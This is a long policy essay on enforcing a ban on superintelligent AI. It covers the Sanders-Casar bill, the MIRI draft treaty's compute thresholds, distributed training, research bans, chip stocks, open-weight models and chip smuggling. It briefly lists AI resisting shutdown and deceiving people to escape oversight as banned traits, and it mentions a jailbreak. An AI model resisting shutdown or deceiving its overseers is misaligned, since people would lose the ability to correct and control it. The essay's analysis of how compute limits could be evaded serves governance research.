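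Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Present models arguably do that already. By 23 September, their press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The later wording is less likely to ban products already on sale, but someone would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the AI with an average person or an expert.

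The broadest part of the bill may be its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a phrase quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Teknófilo lists these as substantially speeding up AI research, getting into protected infrastructure without permission, resisting shutdown, helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, improving themselves without human help, and deceiving people to escape oversight. After the Hugging Face break-in, the department might find that an existing model has one of these characteristics. Teknófilo also raises the question of how anyone would measure a dangerous capability before it did harm, and the bill's scope would depend on the answer.

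Decision-makers who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its charter and assets.

The bill's prospects have improved a little since September. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the party to make the pause and the ban its first priority. But the current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Trump could veto new ones. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release, The Standard reports.

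Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people in the technology industry object to a pause in one country without an international agreement. The MIRI draft gives them some support, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. The bill would tell the new department to seek agreements abroad, but the pause would take effect without them.

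### Algorithmic progress and threshold drift

Because of algorithmic progress, each of these numbers buys less safety every year. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will then take 10²² after this many years:

ln(100) / ln(*r*)

By then, a developer could achieve, without any monitoring, a capability that the MIRI draft puts out of reach today. Published estimates of *r* range from about 3 to about 60, so the result depends heavily on which estimate is used.

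| Yearly fall in computing needed | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate, which the MIRI draft uses, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. The data were also consistent with a halving time of anywhere from five to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year, so even this historical rate is quite uncertain.

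Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated the rate at roughly 6 in late 2025, using scores on many tests of ability. That December Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author, suggested that it might be as high as 60, in an analysis he presented as rough. He looked at how much less training later models needed to match a frontier model's earlier score.

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Measures of text prediction miss much of what post-training adds, while test scores include it. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers (called distillation). Scher's catching-up rate would be more relevant to a coalition that wanted to stop a defeated country from rebuilding its wartime models. The slower rates are probably a better guide to how soon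 someone could build a system more capable than any that existed when the ban began.

A ban might itself slow the drift. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that much of the measured progress since 2012 came from improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. The biggest was the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. If a treaty kept runs small, developers would gain less from such improvements and have fewer chips for experiments. Neither effect would limit distillation much, because developers could still train new models on the outputs of existing ones.

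Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. At the threefold rate, matching it in late 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would still ban. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow under monitoring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, beats the Llama model on many reasoning tests and took about an eighth of the computing, so the sixfold rate looks closer to recent experience, at least for reasoning.

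The coalition could lower its thresholds to keep up. In the MIRI draft, the Technical Body could do this unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and its director could make emergency changes for up to thirty days. But regular cuts would soon affect people with home computers. At the threefold rate, after 4.2 years the monitoring threshold would have to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP and the chip limit to 0.16 of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could reach 10²⁰ FLOP in nine days to a month. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

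### Scattered training and longer running

The chip limit also rests on the assumption that the chips for a large run must be in one place. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips train copies of the same model and combine their results only occasionally. In a test with eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while the groups exchanged 1/500 as much data.

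In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s on three continents, in groups of eight. Each group was half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for the run, six times the draft's monitoring threshold.

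INTELLECT-1 was still far smaller than a frontier model. Ten clusters of 16 H100s, with about $5 million worth of chips, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months if no time were lost in coordination. In practice, coordination would take time, so the project would need more clusters. A secret project would also need more sites and more people, any of whom might talk. A government or a rich company could run one, but it probably could not approach the scale of today's largest runs without attracting attention.

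A developer can also improve results without further training by letting a model work longer on each problem. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition with one attempt at each. When OpenAI ran it 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, it solved 83 per cent. The weights were the same in both cases, so the extra computing would not count towards a training threshold.

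Scher and colleagues say this trend is an early sign that their draft may rely too heavily on training limits. They think the draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but less so the longer they waited. Inspectors might notice the extra computing needed to get gains from longer running. Running a model 64 times takes 64 times the computing, so anyone who wanted to do this at scale would again need a large data centre.

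### Critics of computing thresholds

Some critics think counting FLOP is the wrong approach. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a state safety bill that year for a similar reason. The bill applied to expensive models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

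AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler took a more moderate position the same year. They defended a computing threshold as a first filter, because regulators can measure the computing used early and cheaply, but thought regulators should examine the model itself before deciding what to require of its developer. The MIRI draft does something similar between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

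These critics were discussing regulation, where a threshold determines which companies have to test their models or report to a government, and a mistake means that a company does too much paperwork or too little. Under a ban, a threshold set too high would allow the forbidden system, and one set too low would close legitimate laboratories, so the critics' objections are stronger against a ban. But their preferred alternative, judging each model by what it can do, also works less well for a ban, because somebody has to build the model first. A coalition would probably have to accept a crude threshold and revise it often.

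### The ban on research

To address drift, MIRI proposes restricting the research that causes it. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting computing alone would let capabilities keep growing through better methods. Steady progress would be dangerous, but they worry even more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Another jump like that, or a completely different approach to AI that needed few chips, could undermine the limits with little warning.

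The draft would restrict work on training methods that greatly increase general capability or reduce the computing it requires. It would also restrict work on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would review some of this research and prohibit the rest. Researchers could still develop narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars.

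Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors could enforce the ban on research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Developers doing monitored training would have to keep to approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in their code would be evidence of forbidden research. Checking code seems the most practical of these measures, since inspectors would already be at the site.

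The history of the transformer shows how much inspectors could miss if they watched only large training runs. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the design in 2017. They trained the larger of their two main models in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of MIRI's monitoring threshold. But showing how capable the design could become took much larger runs over the following years, and a treaty could have stopped some of those. A research ban might therefore delay the use of a discovery even if it failed to prevent the discovery.

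The number of people with the right skills may also become a poor guide. If permitted AI models can do AI research, a small group could do work that once took a large laboratory, and there would be fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger and want a halt before anyone builds systems that can largely automate AI development, but a ban adopted after a war might come too late for that.

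Scientists would have reason to object even if the ban worked. Whether a method is prohibited depends on whether it moves AI significantly "toward superintelligent performance", and researchers often cannot know this before they try it. A method can also make AI safer and more capable at once. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots successful products. MIRI wants safety research to continue during the halt, so inspectors would have to judge many such cases, and cautious researchers might avoid this kind of work altogether.

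MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The doctrine was hard to enforce in 1979, when the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, drawn largely from public sources. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. Readers of nuclear secrets still needed uranium or plutonium to use them, whereas someone who read about a better AI training method might need only chips that the treaty allowed them to own.

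Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track scientists and centralise computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

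That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt it is coming would see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection against a danger that may never arrive. The safeguards would also be weakest after a war with a clear winner, because the victors would be supervising the defeated country's scientists, who would have little say in how narrow the supervisory powers were or when they ended.

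## Dealing with the chips, models and researchers that already exist

Enforcers would have to control chips and models as well as supervise scientists, because nearly everything a ban on advanced AI restricted would already exist when it took effect. Companies would have chips in their data centres, people all over the world would have copies of the models, and thousands of researchers would know how to build more. Inspectors can count and move chips. Model weights and researchers are harder to control, because anyone who has the weights can copy them without leaving a trace, and researchers can emigrate.

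### The world stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, up from about 12 million in mid-2025. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would bring the stock to about 31 million. At that pace, a coalition that spent a year negotiating would face a stock more than twice as large as when it started.

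These totals are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and a typical figure could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total, after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. A coalition could demand the chipmakers' own records, which should give a much more accurate count.

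Even perfect sales records would not show where every chip was. New chips can take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would have missed the rest, which were in warehouses, in transit or waiting to be connected.

Existing chips would be easier to control because a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the world's total is in the United States. If the United States were among the victors, a ban on the loser alone would leave most of the world's chips outside the ban. Closing the leading laboratories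 would not be enough either, because the five largest AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips, so they are a poor guide if the coalition wants to limit how much existing models are run as agents on long tasks. According to Epoch AI's model, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, a far bigger advantage than it has in arithmetic. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3. Either way, a list of missing chips should record each chip's type as well as the total.

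### Registering and moving the chips

Appendix D of the MIRI draft treaty sets out a procedure for bringing existing chips under control. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would first have to report it to the national authorities, who would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The authorities could then visit buyers who had declared nothing. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records, since a government might help to hide its own chips.

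Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly keep working where they were, once inspectors had installed cameras, seals and devices that limit the flow of data. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a monitored site, and international inspectors would accompany major transfers. The owners could sell the chips to the government or keep them and use them remotely for permitted work, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

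Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters because these could break the training limit fastest, and they set their deadlines on that basis. For their figures, they assume that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two and a half times the cautious rate used for the earlier estimate of five years on 16 chips.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
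|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

The authorities would find clusters of most sizes just before they could complete a prohibited run. The largest could finish before they were found, so inspectors would have to be on site when the ban was announced. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents in advance. That is reasonable in peacetime, but after a sudden attack the coalition might have to start with whatever its intelligence agencies already knew.

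A few sites hold a large share of the chips, so the plan should secure most chips early even though most clusters would take much longer. It is weaker against an owner who expects the ban. Negotiations would give companies and governments months of warning, and a chip removed from a data centre before the first day would be missing from that site's declaration, leaving only the sales records to show that it had existed.

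### The time and cost of destruction

Chemical weapons show how long it can take to destroy a declared stockpile under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy theirs, with a possible extension to 2012. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023.

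The United States began its programme to destroy its chemical weapons before the treaty banning them existed. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to finish by 1994 for about $1.7 billion. It took almost three decades longer and cost roughly $40 billion. The agents were poisonous and some of the shells leaked, so the army had to build special plants near the storage sites. People who lived nearby objected to incinerators, and in Colorado and Kentucky the government switched to other methods. Once the treaty was in force, international inspectors watched the work. They could confirm that a government had destroyed the weapons it declared, but it could still hide others. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes in 2013 and 2014 and still used chemical weapons afterwards.

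Destroying chips would be much simpler technically, since an industrial shredder can do it. The main cost would be compensation. Old nerve gas had no commercial value, but 20 million H100-equivalents would be worth more than $600 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. The real figure would be lower because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. This expense is a good practical reason to let owners keep most of their chips under monitoring. But the chips would still exist if the ban collapsed, and a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once.

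### Missing chips

An inventory of this size could be very accurate and still leave enough chips for a serious violation. Suppose the coalition accounted for 99.9 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents. The missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000 chips. At the cautious rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. The time to reach the draft's upper training limit would be:

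10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, it would take 14 hours. The error Epoch AI corrected in April was 50 times as large as this one.

The calculation assumes that one owner has all 20,000 chips and can connect them. The chips alone would draw 14 megawatts, and the whole site would draw about twice that by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so inspectors could look for its power use. Chips scattered among thousands of hobbyists and small firms would be much less dangerous. Whether a single government or company could have taken the missing chips therefore matters more than how many are missing.

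The MIRI draft also allows for some uncertainty by design. It lets sets of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored sites, so 20,000 chips could sit legally in 1,250 separate places, and their owners would break the rule only if they brought the sets together.

Nuclear accounting suggests that 99.9 per cent is ambitious. In a 1996 history of US plutonium, the Department of Energy could not account for about 2.8 of the 111 tonnes that the country had made or acquired, which it attributed mainly to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. Chips should be easier to track because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But chips also break, and if one in a hundred failed every year, owners would hand in 200,000 failed chips annually, ten times the number missing in the example. Inspectors would have to make sure that each was the chip listed on the certificate.

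A war would make existing chips harder to account for. When a missile hits a data centre, fire can destroy the chips, their labels and the owner's records together, and thieves may reach the ruins before inspectors do. An owner could then report that all the chips had burned, and the coalition might have no way to check. Older electricity bills and satellite pictures would give a rough idea of how much equipment the site once held, but they could not show what was removed shortly before the attack.

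Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows that missing records can also make an innocent explanation look like a lie. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present and without keeping full records. UN inspectors spent years trying to reconcile the figures. In 1998 they found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had claimed, so those bombs might still exist. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators found no such stockpile and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. A coalition counting chips after a war would need to decide in advance how large a discrepancy it would accept. It would also be wise to reward owners who kept the remains of destroyed chips for inspection.

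### Models on company servers

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly users can lose access to a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *Who pulls the plug?* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

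CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no practical way to separate its users by nationality. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script to check when Fable 5 would stop answering. His access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

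Anthropic complied, although it disputed the reason. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round the model's safety rules, and that other public models could do the same thing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The speed is encouraging for a future coalition, but the order worked because the company was under the government's jurisdiction and chose to obey, so a foreign coalition would have needed Washington's help.

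The suspension also ended access to the models but left Anthropic with the weights, so it could have turned the models back on. A ban that required deletion would have to cover backup copies and any copies held by partners. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from cloud companies. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service, which OpenAI does not operate. A shutdown order would therefore have to go to the cloud companies as well as the developers.

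Inspectors could watch staff wipe the known copies of a model, but they could not prove that no others existed. An employee or a spy might have taken one years earlier. A coalition might also want to keep one copy under guard, because investigators would need it to work out what had gone wrong, but the coalition would then have to trust whoever controlled access to it.

### Open-weight models

No government can switch off an open-weight model in this way. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests but could not recover the copies already made. Since then, many companies have published weights on purpose, so there are now far more copies, and most of their owners have broken no rule.

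How much this matters depends on how good the open models are when the ban begins. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, the highest at that time. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A gap in points is hard to convert into months, but Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026 it still described open models like DeepSeek's as not far behind in quality.

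If a ban stopped all new training, anyone with enough chips could still do at least as much as the best open model available at the time allowed. Delaying the ban by a year would raise that minimum, probably by a lot. This is one of the better arguments for an early ban, although an approaching ban would also give companies and governments a reason to publish their best weights before the deadline. A government that expected to lose a war might publish its weights so that the victors could not take the technology away.

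The MIRI draft would do little about people who ran existing models on a small scale. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has a trillion weights and needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the model fits on a cluster that its owner could keep at home without telling anyone. A coalition that considered Kimi K2 too dangerous to run would have to set a much lower chip limit and search many more buildings.

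A ban could still make open models harder to use. Governments could order websites and cloud companies to stop offering the banned ones, which would cut off casual users and most businesses. Control over large data centres would prevent anyone from openly running the models on a large scale. The models would also gradually fall behind, since nobody could legally give them a major upgrade. A determined group could still get them and use them for tasks such as writing software.

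Criminal penalties for possessing a model would be hard to enforce fairly. The police could search a suspect's drives, but the owner could rename or encrypt the files, and a person might have downloaded a model years before it became illegal. An amnesty would probably remove more copies than surprise searches. Even so, the coalition would have to plan as if its enemies had every model that was open on the first day of the ban.

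### Research controls in Germany and Japan

After the Second World War, the Allies tried to control what defeated scientists could work on. Britain held ten leading German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at a country house near Cambridge for six months in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The recordings helped show how far Germany had been from building a bomb. A coalition after an AI war would similarly want to know how far work on secret models had progressed.

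In April 1946 the four occupying powers issued Control Council Law No. 25 on scientific research in Germany. It banned military research and applied research in fields including nuclear physics, aircraft design and rocket engines. Other research needed permission, and institutes had to report on their work. The occupiers controlled the buildings, the money and the borders, so they had far more power over German science than any inspectorate has over a sovereign country.

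The controls prevented Germany from rebuilding its weapons programmes during the occupation, but the occupiers wanted German expertise for themselves. The United States brought in about 1,600 German specialists, among them the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 to work in its factories and institutes, many of them against their will. Other engineers left because they could not do their old jobs at home. Kurt Tank, who had designed fighter planes for Germany, built a jet fighter in Argentina and later another in India, where the restrictions on German aircraft work did not apply.

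In November 1945, American soldiers occupying Japan broke up five cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research, in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto, and dumped some of the parts in the sea. The cyclotrons could not have produced useful quantities of bomb material, and the physicist Yoshio Nishina had wanted his for work in biology and medicine. American scientists protested, and the War Department admitted its mistake. Inspectors who had to decide quickly which data centres to close could likewise shut down a hospital's computers by mistake.

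The Allies also banned all aviation work in Japan until 1952. Many aircraft engineers moved to the car and railway industries. One of them, Tadanao Miki, had designed a suicide plane for the navy and later helped design the first Shinkansen high-speed train, which opened in 1964. The move worked well because a growing civilian economy needed almost the same skills. AI researchers could also find other work in their field if a treaty allowed narrow applications such as medical software, although more of that work might be useful in a secret programme.

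Neither country's restrictions lasted long. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, and West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and had a research reactor running by 1957. The scientists had kept their knowledge through ten years of control, but their governments either no longer wanted the weapons or could rely on American protection instead.

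### Jobs for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists went unpaid for months, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists directly for civilian research. More than 70,000 scientists and technicians took part over roughly two decades. A 1992 US law, cited by Scher and colleagues, also provided up to 750 visas for Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

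The best evidence that the grants helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured only what people said they might do, not how many would have gone. Scientists willing to leave may also have been less likely to apply for grants.

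Some of the money also went to the wrong people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects from a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid on them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. An AI programme would also have trouble deciding who was eligible, because a job title rarely shows whether someone knows how to train a frontier model. Political support ran out as well. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, and left in 2015.

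The number of people would be manageable, since MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, no more than the Moscow centre supported. Pay looks like a bigger obstacle. Unpaid Russian physicists could be grateful for a few hundred dollars a month, while Meta offered top AI researchers enormous packages in 2025. Those salaries would fall once a ban closed the companies' frontier projects, and the coalition would then have to outbid only the secret programmes. Many researchers would probably accept less money for legal work near their families, particularly if they had just seen what an AI war could do.

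A victorious government would also be tempted to hire the loser's best researchers for its own programme, as the Americans and Soviets did after 1945. This would stop them from working for a rival, but it would convince everyone else that the victors meant to keep advanced AI for themselves, and the remaining researchers would have less reason to tell inspectors what they knew.

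## Controlling new chips: supply chains and smuggling

Registering existing chips would achieve little if factories kept making new ones for anyone who could pay. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025. A coalition would therefore have to control production from the first day of a ban and track each new chip to its buyer. Controlling the factories would be easier than tracking the chips, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips but almost any trader can resell them.

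### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies, mostly in different countries, before anyone can use it.

| Step | What happens | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei |
| Lithography machines | Toolmakers build the machines that print circuits with light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication | Factories print the circuits on silicon | TSMC (Taiwan), SMIC (China) |
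| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack fast memory that feeds the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | A factory joins the processor and the memory | TSMC |
| Servers | Assemblers build the chips into computers | Supermicro, Dell, Wiwynn and others |
| Distribution | Traders resell the servers | Many firms |
| Cloud rental | Data centres rent out computing over the internet | Many firms |

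Control is strongest at lithography. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines and repeat some steps, which is slower and wastes more silicon. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced machines before 2030.

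Less advanced equipment is harder to restrict. ASML still sells older machines to China and, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from there. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* cites a Nikkei Asia analysis that found China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia in 2025, compared with about $2 billion directly from the United States. American toolmakers have factories in both countries, so much of this trade is probably legal.

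A few companies also dominate chip fabrication and memory production, but Chinese firms have still obtained foreign-made processors and memory. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

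Once a chip leaves the packaging plant, the number of companies that handle it grows quickly. Some server makers have moved assembly to Malaysia, where Wiwynn has a plant and Supermicro's new one could produce up to 5,000 racks of servers a month (TrendForce, 2025). Their customers can resell the servers or rent out the computing, and renters can use the chips without moving them across a border. Because TSMC packages most of these chips, a coalition would do best to record each chip's serial number at the packaging plant and make every later owner account for it.

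### A war among the suppliers

A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips. The coalition would then have far fewer new chips to track, and nobody could replace the factories quickly or in secret. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and did not begin large-scale production there until late 2024, even though it was building in peacetime and had full access to ASML's machines.

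Scarcity would also make a ban harder to enforce. Smugglers would earn more from each existing chip. Governments that had lost their supply would want their own factories, and after some years the coalition might have to watch a dozen sites instead of a few. China would probably have the strongest motive to build them. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey modelled a shock to Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

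A war that left the factories standing could still divide the countries that control them. Today's restrictions depend on cooperation between the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If one of them stayed neutral or changed sides, its companies could supply whoever the others were trying to cut off. Capturing TSMC's factories intact would be of limited use to an army, because the machines need foreign spare parts and engineers. After a cyberattack or a loss of control, the whole supply chain might be undamaged, so the coalition would need all five governments from the start.

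### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and has since loosened some of them. These controls are the best current evidence of how well a coalition could keep new chips from a country that wants them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

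Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with court cases and press investigations of diversion, the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. The chips in these cases added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

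Epoch AI based its second estimate on the market inside China. It multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. The median result was about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values from these ranges and combined the results, giving more weight to the first method.

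The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, the true total is a quarter larger than the known cases, but if 10 per cent is detected, it is ten times as large. The known total is also less reliable than the number of cases suggests, because two cases account for about nine-tenths of it. One is the Supermicro case, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been in storage, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them was smuggled. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

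The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024 alone in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median was around 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. The two figures are close partly because Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

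Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. That sum would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at $18,000 to $25,000 each, roughly the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases. Smuggling through Malaysia alone could then account for about a fifth to a quarter of the median estimate.

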